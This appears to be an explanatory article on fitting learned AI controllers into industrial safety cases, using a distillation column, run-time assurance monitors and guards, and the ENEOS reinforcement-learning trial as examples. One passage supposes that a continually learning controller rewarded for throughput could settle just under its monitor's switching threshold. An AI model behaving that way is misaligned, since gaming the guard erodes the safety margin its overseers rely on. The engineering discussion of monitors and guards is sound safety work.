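# Bottom-up and top-down integration of AI components into safety cases for industrial control systems

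## Industrial control systems, safety cases and the two directions of argument

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and actuators that runs a physical process, such as refining oil, treating water or making paper. Security documents use the term operational technology (OT) for the same equipment. Most of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote. Some operators now add learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Examples are a program that has learned how much steam to send to a vessel and one that recognises people in camera images.

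An operator who adds a learned component must still justify the claim that the plant is acceptably safe. Operators usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A learned component can enter the safety case in two ways. Bottom-up integration confines the component to a bounded subsystem, gives that subsystem its own assurance case, and builds the plant's safety case from parts assured in this way. Top-down integration starts from the hazards of the whole plant, builds an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and derives the component's requirements from that argument.

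### The layers of a plant

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Reboilers add heat at the bottom, and a condenser, usually fed with cooling water, removes it at the top. If the condenser stops while the reboilers keep running, vapour accumulates and the pressure rises. A column holds a great deal of energy, and *Instrumented Protective Systems for Distillation Operations* warns that over-pressure can lead to a catastrophic incident.

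Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, simulated this failure on two existing columns in a Malaysian refinery complex. Their column C-1 shows a plant's layers in roughly the order rising pressure reaches them.

The basic process control system is the layer that keeps the process at its set points. On C-1 it adjusts the steam to one reboiler to hold a temperature, and it keeps the pressure at or below 18.3 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure). Nobody relies on it as the main protection. Alarms and the people who answer them come next. After the simulated loss of cooling water, the pressure reached 20.5 barg in just under seven minutes and set off a "high-high" alarm. Operators then had about two minutes to isolate the column before the relief valves opened. Mukharror and colleagues cite an industry guideline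 that treats ten minutes as a comfortable response time, and they do not count the alarm as an independent layer of protection.

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Teaching slides from Purdue University show it beside the control loop with its own pressure transmitter, logic and valve. On C-1, the system's high-pressure trip cuts off the steam at 20.5 barg. As the last protection, five relief valves open at 21.3 barg and vent the vapour.

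In the simulation, the steam trip worked as designed, but the pressure kept rising because the trip does not affect two of the three reboilers on C-1, which take their heat from an upstream unit. The relief valves opened just before nine minutes, the pressure fell, the valves closed, and the cycle began again. An argument that relies on the trip must therefore claim both that it will act on demand and that its action will be enough to stop the pressure rising. The reliability figures below apply only to the first claim.

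The consultancy Kenexis observes in *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column* that well-designed columns almost never have an instrumented safety function against over-pressure, because the American pressure-vessel code already requires relief valves that can relieve over-pressure from any conceivable cause. A learned controller cannot alter these mechanical valves, but it can change how often the plant needs them.

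### Risk and the numbers attached to a safety function

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition (since replaced by a 2016 edition) of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. On the column, over-pressure is the hazard, and the risk depends on how often the vessel might rupture and who would be nearby. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are taken into account.

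Residual risk is never zero. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the standard definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and notes that somebody has to decide what is acceptable. In Britain the legal test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that "reasonably practicable" refers to the cost and effort of reducing the risk further. IEC 61511 describes a similar rule, also widely accepted outside Britain, of adding measures until their cost becomes disproportionate to the risk they remove. According to Ladkin (2008), the British safety regulator measures compliance with ALARP against IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC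 61511 derives.

A safety function is an action that prevents or limits a specific hazardous event; the high-pressure trip is one. Its demand rate is how often per year the process calls on it, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when called on. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation between them:

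PFD = h / d

where d is the demand rate and h is the rate of hazardous events that get through. A function with a PFD of 0.01 that faces one demand every ten years lets through one event in a thousand years, on average. Read from right to left, the formula turns a tolerable event rate into a requirement: decide on h, estimate d, and the quotient is the worst PFD the function may have.

Standards sort these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below apply to low-demand operation, which the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines as at most one demand a year.

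| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and under IEC 61511 designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, by changing the process or adding protection layers. When demands come more often than once a year, the standard normally replaces PFD with a rate of dangerous failures per hour. This rate also suits functions that act continuously, such as controllers, which the PFD scale fits badly. Standards separately limit how much risk reduction can be credited to ordinary control.

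Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure over a large population of similar parts. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, nobody can statistically quantify systematic failures, such as those caused by a wrong requirement or a programming error, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Engineers therefore meet a SIL partly by calculation and partly by disciplined development. A learned controller does not wear out, and its characteristic errors are all systematic.

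Protection layers multiply risk reduction only if they fail independently. Two independent layers that each fail once in a hundred demands fail together once in ten thousand. A common-cause failure is a single event or weakness that defeats two supposedly independent protections. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2019), describes a site where the material tended to solidify if it stopped moving, and where staff habitually bypassed safeguards to keep production going. They had bypassed the pressure interlock and disabled relief valves that leaked after earlier openings. Then a partial power trip drove the pressure up to a dangerous level. An electronic interlock and a mechanical valve share no parts, and a diagram of the plant would have shown two layers. But if a habit like this leaves both out of service for one day in a hundred, they fail together at least once in a hundred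 demands, which is at least a hundred times as often as the multiplied figure.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport long meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) recounts that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a developer could obey the rules without ever examining the safety of the system as a whole. British safety case practice began in the nuclear and offshore industries. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the government set up a licensing regime under which nuclear operators justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's 1990 inquiry report recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case to the regulator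 for each installation, and 1992 regulations made this a legal duty.

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a column running on its normal feed does not cover a different feed. Whoever makes the case bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Critics argue that an adequate case is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one gives false assurance. Little empirical evidence shows whether safety cases reduce accidents, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

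Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. Dong and colleagues name two notations as the most popular. Claims-Arguments-Evidence starts from a top claim; an argument connects it to sub-claims, and the branches continue down until each ends in evidence. Assumptions that need a defence of their own become side-claims. Goal Structuring Notation has much the same structure under other names, with goals in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence, which it calls solutions, in circles. In either notation, a fragment for the column might run like this:

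- Claim (goal): the risk from over-pressure on the column, on its normal feed, is as low as reasonably practicable.
  - Argument (strategy): take each cause of over-pressure separately.
    - Sub-claim: loss of cooling water will not rupture the vessel. Evidence: relief-valve sizing calculations and the dynamic simulation.
    - Sub-claim: the control system rarely sends too much steam, and the plant survives when it does. Evidence: operating records, trip tests, the same sizing calculations.
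  - Side-claim (assumption): the list of causes is complete.

The side-claim is the part that no test of any single component can support.

### Why learned components strain the practice

According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), developers of critical software normally show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program is harmless. A learned controller disrupts the second step because its developers have no complete specification of what it should do in each state of the column. They can write down limits it must respect and a score it should maximise, but these don't give them enough to check the program line by line. The controller's behaviour comes from a finite set of examples or trials, and its internal workings are opaque even to the people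 who trained it.

Testing alone can support a very low failure rate only if it runs for a very long time. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs another n hours without failure is about even. To support a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which is roughly what aircraft need, testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Process plants have far less demanding targets, and at a PFD of around one in a thousand direct testing begins to look feasible. The test cases must still be a fair random sample of the conditions the system will meet, and the method for judging each result must be correct. Real cooling-water failures on one column are too few to supply such a sample, so most test demands would have to come from a simulator, and the safety case would then have to defend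 the simulator's accuracy too.

Assessors can draw stronger conclusions from testing when they already know the design. On Bloomfield and Rushby's account, assessors who are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults can take n failure-free hours as support for roughly another 10n. But that confidence comes from examining how the system works, which assessors largely cannot do with a learned component. Retraining weakens the statistical argument further, because the argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a retrained controller is in effect a new one. Unless somebody can show which properties survived retraining, the old test hours provide little evidence about the new controller.

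Engineers have had some of these worries before. Lundteigen writes that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software seemed less transparent than hard-wired relays, its faults could lie hidden for years, and it was easy to change. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now ordinary. This precedent gives some reason to think that methods for learned components will mature too, but it does not supply those methods, because engineers addressed the worries about conventional software largely by developing it from written requirements and reviewing it against them.

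### The two directions on the column

Suppose a learned controller takes over the steam valve on column C-1. An engineer arguing bottom-up first restricts the controller to normal operation and adds a simple limiter that rejects any command outside a fixed band. The engineer then writes a component-level assurance case whose main claim is that this subsystem never commands more heat than the condenser can remove. From this case and similar ones for the trip and the relief valves, the engineer concludes that the column is safe.

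The last step is the weak point. If the cooling water fails, the condenser removes no heat, and the pressure can climb while the subsystem stays inside its fixed band, because whoever set the band assumed a working condenser. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst recent accidents arose from interactions between components that each met their requirements. Using a component in a different setting causes similar problems. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report from their own work on an electric-vehicle motor that analysing a part independently of its use is harder than analysing an actual design, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement in which the part might be installed. In the Malaysian simulations, a failure of the reflux, the condensed liquid that normally returns to the column, raised the pressure in column C-1 by about 0.4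 bar, but in the neighbouring column C-2 it opened the relief valves within about ten minutes. A component-level case that treated reflux failure as harmless would therefore hold for C-1 but not for C-2.

To argue from the top down, the engineer starts with the rupture of the vessel and asks what could lead to it, such as lost cooling, blocked outlets or too much heat. Dong and colleagues set out a procedure for systems with learned parts. The engineer first uses a structured review called HAZOP (hazard and operability study) to ask what would follow if each quantity were too high, too low or absent. A fault tree then traces the unwanted event back to combinations of basic failures, and the engineer divides the tolerable probability of the event among them. On the column, "learned controller sends too much steam" would be one of several basic failures, each with its own permitted frequency.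 The permitted frequency for this failure may be fairly high because the trip and the relief valves can still prevent a rupture.

This argument covers lost cooling from the outset because it begins with the pressure, not the controller. However, the tree omits any cause that nobody thought of. The division of probabilities also assumes that the layers fail independently, or that the tree includes whatever connects them. The permitted frequency is only a requirement until somebody produces evidence that the controller meets it, and producing that evidence brings back the difficulties with testing. In practice, safety engineers work in both directions. McDermid and colleagues describe fault trees, which run from a hazard down to its causes, alongside failure modes and effects analysis, which runs from a component's known failures up to their consequences. Both notations put the top claim at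 the top of the page, so a finished diagram may not show which claim the engineers settled first.

### Direction is one question and trust is another

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between taking credit for the learned component and taking credit only for the guards around it. A guard is a simpler component that watches the learned component or the plant state and can override the learned component. A case at any point on this spectrum can run bottom-up or top-down, so the direction of argument doesn't determine which components the case trusts. For the steam controller, the combinations are as follows:

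| | Trust in the learned controller | Trust in what surrounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument runs upwards | Tests and analysis show that the controller itself respects its limits; the column's case then uses it as an assured part. | The limiter enforces the limits whatever the controller does; the column's case then uses controller and limiter together as one assured part. |
| Argument runs downwards | The over-pressure target gives the controller a demanding failure rate, and test evidence has to show that it meets that rate. | The analysis assumes that the controller fails often, and the trip and relief valves supply nearly all the risk reduction. |

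Confinement appears in both rows. In an upward argument, the limiter makes a component-level claim possible at all, because the claim then requires examining a few lines of conventional logic instead of a trained network. In a downward argument, the same limiter is another safeguard that must fail before the pressure rises, and the credit it receives depends on its reliability and independence.

Layers can lose their independence by sharing a single instrument. Suppose the limiter relaxes or tightens its band according to the column pressure, which it reads from the same transmitter as the learned controller. If the transmitter sticks at a low value, the controller increases the steam command and the limiter lets it through. This one fault invalidates the component-level claim in the upward argument and removes a layer from the downward argument. If the trip also reads that transmitter, the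 plant has no instrumented protection left against the error. Where a device's failure would both cause a demand on the protection and impair the response to it, IEC 61511 allows control and protection to share the device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

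## An AI controller added to a plant that already has a safety function

A plant already has working control logic when someone proposes adding a learned controller, and many plants also have a separate trip. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argue that a company operating such a plant can often forgo safety assurance for the AI itself and concentrate on assuring the parts around it. They sketch safety arguments for two upgrades, one to a plant with an independent safety function and one to a plant without. Both examples are simplified to show the principles. The paper reports no installation or trial, and it leaves human operators out of the analysis.

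### The case against assuring the AI itself

AI is software, so Winther and Fredriksen expect an AI with a safety-critical task to need the same level of assurance as any other safety-critical software. Testing alone cannot provide that assurance, so designers also need methods that constrain the AI or look inside it. Designers can limit themselves to AI techniques they know how to assure, but this makes most machine learning hard to use. They can write rules the model must obey during training, but they cannot easily tell whether the rules are complete, and cautious rules limit what the model can learn. They can also check each output as the system runs and discard any that breaks a rule. This leaves the AI more freedom than the other methods, but the checker will also discard good commands that break its rules.

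The alternative starts from what the operator wants the AI to do, which is usually something other than safety. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car with adaptive cruise control and a separate collision-avoidance system. AI can make the cruise control smoother, while collision avoidance can use radar or laser ranging with simple rules and keep the car safe whatever the cruise control does. If the AI behaves oddly, it triggers collision avoidance too often, which is a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Designers much prefer this because reliability usually requires far less rigorous evidence than safety.

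The steam controller on column C-1, the Malaysian refinery column, is in a similar position. It is meant to save steam and keep the product within specification. The column already had a high-pressure trip and relief valves when the controller was added.

### Upgrading a plant with an independent safety function

Scenario 1 in the paper assumes that the existing control system performs fairly well and seldom triggers the safety function. It also assumes that engineers have already assured the safety function and that it is adequately independent of the control system. The upgrade keeps the control system and the safety function, and adds an AI and a monitor. In each cycle, the control system reads the sensors and then commands the actuators, and the monitor decides whether the AI or the old control logic will control the process in the next cycle. This decision depends on the state of the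 plant, not on the AI's command, so an unusual command goes through as long as the pressure stays well inside its bounds.

The old safety argument relied on the safety function and its independence from the control system. The new one needs evidence that neither the monitor nor the AI can affect the safety function. Winther and Fredriksen see no reason why this should be a serious problem, since the engineers have already shown that the old control system cannot affect it. The operator also has to pay for developing the monitor and documenting the additional independence.

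The evidence for C-1 would be a list of things that the AI and the trip do not share. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, states the strict form of the rule, which is that a safety instrumented system must have no sensing, logic or final elements in common with the ordinary control layer. An AI server is likely to bring new network connections, power supplies and maintenance staff, and perhaps new routes for an attacker, so the old analysis does not automatically apply. *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, reports examples of weak risk management in the development and use of AI systems and says that the existing requirements for managing safety barriers also apply to AI.

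Winther and Fredriksen treat the monitor in this upgrade as a reliability measure because the trip provides the safety function. This holds only while demands on the trip stay about as rare as its designers assumed, so the monitor also has some bearing on safety. An operator who left it out to save money would have to redo the risk calculation.

The top-down argument starts with the over-pressure hazard and the existing protection, and it includes the AI only as a possible source of interference. Because the argument does not depend on how the AI works, Winther and Fredriksen say that the AI may keep learning while it controls the plant. The argument uses no test results that retraining could invalidate. However, retraining does invalidate the operating record of how often the monitor had to step in, because that record describes the controller before retraining.

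### Upgrading a plant without one

In scenario 2 the control logic itself keeps the process out of unsafe states, and there is no separate safety function behind it. The upgraded system has the same AI, monitor and old control logic, but the monitor and the old logic together must now provide safety as well as reliability. The operator has to support three claims, which Winther first set out in 2006:

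1. The monitor can detect that the system is outside its defined bounds, and can transfer control to the old logic before the system enters an unsafe state.
2. The old logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail in keeping the plant safe.

For the claims about detection and recovery, Winther and Fredriksen point to existing control theory, in particular control barrier functions. Such a function assigns each state of the plant a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a pressure limit, the simplest choice is the remaining gap, B = P_limit − P. The pressure can never cross the limit if the controller always satisfies

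dB/dt ≥ −kB

where k is a positive constant. The pressure may then rise quickly while it is far from the limit, but the permitted rate shrinks towards zero as the gap closes. To use this as evidence, engineers must show that in every state inside the limit at least one available command satisfies the condition, and that the old logic will choose such a command. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, so the safety case must also defend the model.

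The monitor's claim needs further hardware evidence on transmitter accuracy, detection time, and how often the switch fails to operate. The claim about the old logic also needs more than a record of good service, which shows only that the logic controls the plant well from the plant's usual states. As a backup, it takes over only when an unsafe state is near, and the AI may by then have brought the column to a combination of flows and temperatures that the old logic never produced. Engineers would have to test the old logic from those states, mostly in simulation.

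The third claim is about interference. Winther and Fredriksen regard it as well known, though not trivial, because engineers deal with such claims whenever they demonstrate a safety function's integrity. The evidence would cover shared processors, memory, networks and power. It should also cover the old logic's internal state. Many conventional controllers keep a running sum of past errors to remove a persistent offset. If that sum keeps growing while the AI controls the valve, the old logic can take over with a badly wrong first command, even though no component has broken.

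This is a bottom-up argument. The AI, the monitor and the old logic form one package, and the three claims make up its component-level case. The plant's safety case then relies on this package instead of the old logic alone. The bounds in the first claim still have to come from the hazards of the whole plant. Otherwise the package has the same flaw as the steam limiter whose fixed band assumed a working condenser.

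### Safety bags, Simplex and run-time assurance

Winther and Fredriksen use the term safety bag for an architecture that prevents a failure of the AI from causing a hazardous state. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control systems safely while they run. In Lui Sha's 2001 version, a simple and highly assured controller protects a complex one that performs better. Sha also saw a use for it in industrial control that was not safety-critical, such as semiconductor manufacturing. In 2013, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the same scheme run-time assurance.

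The standards organisation ASTM turned the scheme into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, calls the unassured part the complex function and surrounds it with assured components. An input manager checks the incoming data. A safety monitor monitors the complex function, the larger system or both. A switch connects exactly one source to the output, and one or more recovery functions can take over. ASTM offers this as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing before use that each component is sound. It intends the approach to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

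The complex function can also be a person. ASTM gives the example of a ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters, in which the unassured function is the pilot. The system intervenes only when impact with the ground is imminent. It then hands the aircraft to an autopilot for a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot when the flight path is clear. This shows that the architecture can work in service, at least for a single well-understood hazard with an effective recovery manoeuvre.

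Two of the rules that came out of this work would change how an operator applied the Norwegian proposal. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components that bound a complex function need the same assurance level that its task would demand. In a plant with no separate trip, the monitor would therefore inherit the full safety requirement of the control logic. The other rule concerns coverage. ASTM defines the region in which the system may operate as

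D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

where D_RF is the set of states from which some recovery function can keep the system safe, and D_M is the set in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour. Designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there. Suppose the old logic on a column works only in normal running, and operators start the column up by hand. Start-up then lies outside D_RF, and the AI must stay switched off until it is over.

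### Where the monitor should switch

The monitor has to act before the limit, and how long before depends on the speed of the process. ASTM separates the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross, from a trigger threshold inside them. Between the two lies a recovery region, where the recovery function has control. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. For a pressure limit this gives

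P_switch = P_limit − r(t_d + t_a) − r·t_s/2 − m

Here r is the fastest credible rate of pressure rise, t_d the time to detect the problem, t_a the time to switch over and move the valve, and m a margin for error. The pressure keeps rising for a time t_s after the valve moves. If the rate falls steadily to zero over that time, it averages r/2.

The table applies the formula to C-1. It uses the trip setting as the limit because the monitor should hand over early enough to avoid a shutdown. The trip setting comes from the Malaysian study, and the rate is double that of the study's simulated cooling-water failure, which was roughly 0.3 bar a minute. The delays and the margin are assumptions for illustration.

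| Quantity | Value | Pressure to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure limit (trip setting) | 20.5 barg | |
| Fastest credible rise | 0.6 bar per minute | |
| Detection delay | 15 seconds | 0.15 bar |
| Actuation delay | 15 seconds | 0.15 bar |
| Time for the rise to die away | 60 seconds | 0.30 bar |
| Margin for transmitter and model error | | 0.20 bar |
| **Switching threshold** | **19.7 barg** | **0.80 bar in all** |

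A delay of 30 seconds is plausible for this kind of equipment. PTQ estimates that a safety function takes 15 to 60 seconds to respond in one worked case. A note from InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, discusses the common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the time between its trip point and the hazard. At 0.6 bar a minute, the pressure would take 80 seconds to climb from 19.7 to 20.5 barg, so a 30-second response meets this rule. The note describes the 50% figure as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate, and questions the basis for that judgement.

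The threshold is sensitive to how fast the pressure can rise. If it could rise at 2 bar a minute, the same delays and margin would put the threshold at 18.3 barg, the top of the column's normal range, and control would switch away from the AI whenever the pressure reached that level. Winther and Fredriksen make the general point that their upgrade for a plant without a separate safety function is viable only if the process changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

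No handover threshold helps if the old logic cannot stop the pressure rise. On C-1, the old logic acts on the same steam as the trip. Cutting off that steam did not stop the rise in the simulated cooling-water failure, so a handover at 19.7 barg would not have prevented the trip. The relief valves on C-1 protect against that event. In a plant that relied on the control logic alone, the claim that the old logic can avoid an unsafe state would be false for that event.

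Designers can recover some of the lost range by letting the threshold move. A monitor that measures the actual rate of rise could leave the AI in control at 20 barg when the pressure is almost steady. ASTM permits this, but cautions that moving thresholds may be imprecise and may need an extra safety margin. It also tells designers to prevent frequent switching (chattering). On the column, the monitor might return control to the AI only after the pressure had stayed below 19.2 barg for some minutes.

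### A spectrum of trust and a list of architectures

In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby name the two ends of their spectrum of trust. The trustworthiness perspective takes full credit for the learned components, relying on careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination, while the dependability perspective takes credit only for the guards. The report stays near the dependability end, and they invite others to survey the rest. They compare the approach with earlier methods for using bought-in software, or software of uncertain pedigree, in critical applications.

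Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability end because learned components are too opaque for anyone to show that they are free of faults. To tolerate faults, engineers need only a clear definition of an error, so that something else can detect and correct it. This approach suits process plants, where a pressure limit provides such a definition.

Nuclear power stations usually have several layers of such systems. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system can intervene to keep the plant within a safe envelope while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops the plant when a safety parameter goes out of range. Only the shutdown system has to meet the station's dependability target. Stations have a limitation system because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and it almost certainly makes them rarer. All three systems use traditional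 software.

Winther and Fredriksen's upgrade of a plant with a trip has the same structure. The AI is the control system, the monitor with the old logic acts as the limitation system, and the trip shuts the process down. Conventional plants already have simpler versions of this arrangement. PTQ describes a steam-cooling station where a temperature of 280°C starts a timer instead of an immediate shutdown. Until the timer runs out, the ordinary control system can bring the temperature back down by spraying more cooling water. A middle layer always uses part of the time available to the last one, so the designers must choose a delay that leaves the safety function enough time to act if the control system does nothing.

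Bloomfield and Rushby list eight architectures. They divide the learned part into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses the model to decide what to do.

| | Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI action, no guard | Unassured |
| 2 | As 1, plus a conventional backup guard that does its own sensing | Assurable, if the guard covers the hazards and people can accept its interventions |
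| 3 | As 1, plus a conventional guard that checks actions against the AI's model of the surroundings | Not assurable, because the model may be wrong |
| 4 | 2 and 3 combined | Assurable through the backup guard; the action guard makes its interventions rarer |
| 5 | As 3, with a separate AI perception system for the guard | Not assurable |
| 6 | As 3, with diverse AI perception systems that build one shared model | Weakly assurable |
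| 7 | 2 and 6 combined | Assured through the backup guard, with better grounds for expecting few interventions than in 4 |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards and an assured detector that picks the right one for the conditions | The most attractive, ahead of 7 and then 4 |

Every arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby consider strongly assured has a conventional guard that does not depend on AI perception. Diverse AI systems can add to the assurance, but Bloomfield and Rushby reject multiplying the systems' failure rates together, because difficult circumstances may defeat all of them at once. Winther and Fredriksen describe their design as architecture 2 combined with a safety bag that monitors the state of the plant. Architecture 2 may be enough for a hazard such as over-pressure, which a transmitter measures directly. The more elaborate arrangements were designed with self-driving cars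 in mind, whose conventional sensors give only a crude picture of the road.

### What the guard costs and what it can miss

A guard limits what the operator can gain from the AI. On C-1 the AI can never use the last 0.8 bar below the trip, even if the most economical operating point lies there. Winther and Fredriksen raise this objection to monitors that check the AI's output. They propose monitoring the plant's state instead and intervening at the last possible moment, which lets the AI issue commands that no output rule would approve.

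This answer reduces the loss without removing it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the main controller of a self-driving car must take the emergency system into account when it plans. It may have to reject a manoeuvre that it correctly judges safe and optimal, and choose a worse one, because the first would trigger the emergency system. A steam controller that planned this way would keep well below the 19.7 barg threshold, which lowers the effective limit. If a controller keeps learning, and its training rewards throughput without penalising handovers, it could instead settle just under the threshold, where small disturbances would push it over.

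Frequent interventions are a problem in themselves. In Winther and Fredriksen's design, a handover to the old logic causes little disruption because the plant continues at its pre-upgrade performance, whereas a trip stops production. This is a good reason to keep and maintain the old logic. Where the backup is as crude as emergency braking, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a less drastic guard between the controller and the backup (architectures 4 and 7), or separate guards for different operating conditions (architecture 8). They accept that the layers need to be designed as a whole, since differences between them can cause unintended interventions.

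None of these papers reports how often such a guard intervenes. ASTM leaves the acceptable false-alarm rate to the specification of the larger system. The designer cannot choose this rate freely, because narrowing the margin in the threshold calculation reduces false alarms but causes more late handovers. An operator can at least count the handovers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that warns when a claim in the assurance case may no longer hold. If the case for C-1 assumed two handovers a month and the monitor recorded twenty, the operator would know that something in the case was wrong before the trip had to act.

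A guard also covers only the hazards its designers anticipated. Emergency braking deals with forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also give the opposing view, that the causes hardly matter to a last-second guard because only a few emergency responses are possible. This view is stronger for a column than for a road vehicle, because a relief valve opens at high pressure whatever the cause. But a pressure monitor would not detect the AI letting the liquid at the bottom of the column run low, so each such hazard needs its own bound and recovery.

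The hardest cases are those in which the guard itself needs learned perception. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to other, and so never determined where she was heading. Even a flawless guard would have had no path to check if it used the same perception. For such cases, Winther and Fredriksen look for conventional sensing that can handle the safety part of the job, such as a cable in the road that a car can follow with a few lines of basic code. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest changing the task, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus an isolated track.

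Both replies work only where the operator controls the surroundings, and a plant operator controls them far more than a carmaker does. Where the surroundings cannot be changed, Bloomfield and Rushby propose diversity and defence in depth, and they call assured perception a neglected topic. The problem can also arise in a chemical plant that has no cameras. Suppose the controller on C-1 uses a learned estimate of the mixture's composition because no instrument measures it quickly enough. A guard that enforced a composition limit would have to rely on the same estimate or a different one, whereas a guard on pressure and temperature can use its own transmitters.

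## Learned controllers in live plants: a distillation column and cooling systems

Learned controllers move valves on a distillation column in Japan and run cooling equipment in data centres and large buildings. In the best-documented cases, the operators kept the ability to switch back to their old method of control, much as Winther and Fredriksen propose, and left the plant's conventional protection in place. The operators and their suppliers publish figures on energy and product quality, but none mentions a published safety case, so outsiders have to infer the safety argument from the precautions they describe.

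### The column at Yokkaichi

The distillation column is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that belonged to JSR Corporation until 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Until 2022, operators adjusted two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which covers a 2026 conference talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam, and sudden rain or snow could upset the balance.

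The plant had tried and failed to automate these valves by conventional means. A PID controller, the standard type in process plants, adjusts a valve according to the gap between a measurement and its set point. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and adjusts the set points of the PID controllers. In 2018, Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed an alternative called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). This reinforcement-learning algorithm learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. The resulting controller changes the valve settings directly (Yokogawa, 2022), so a bad output reaches the valve unless some limit stops it, whereas one from APC would first pass through a PID controller.

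The algorithm learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked what the trained controller would have done in past operating conditions, including periods when problems had occurred. They also checked whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions on live data. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), which runs the plant's ordinary control layer. If the engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

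The controller then ran the two valves on its own for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits constrained its outputs, but neither company gives the limits' values. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment did not change, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. According to Sakura, the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Control Global reports that the trial produced no off-specification product and that nobody had to take over manually.

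Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to normal operation through the DCS, but they did not always feel free to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A safety case that relied on this override would have to allow for the time an operator spends asking permission.

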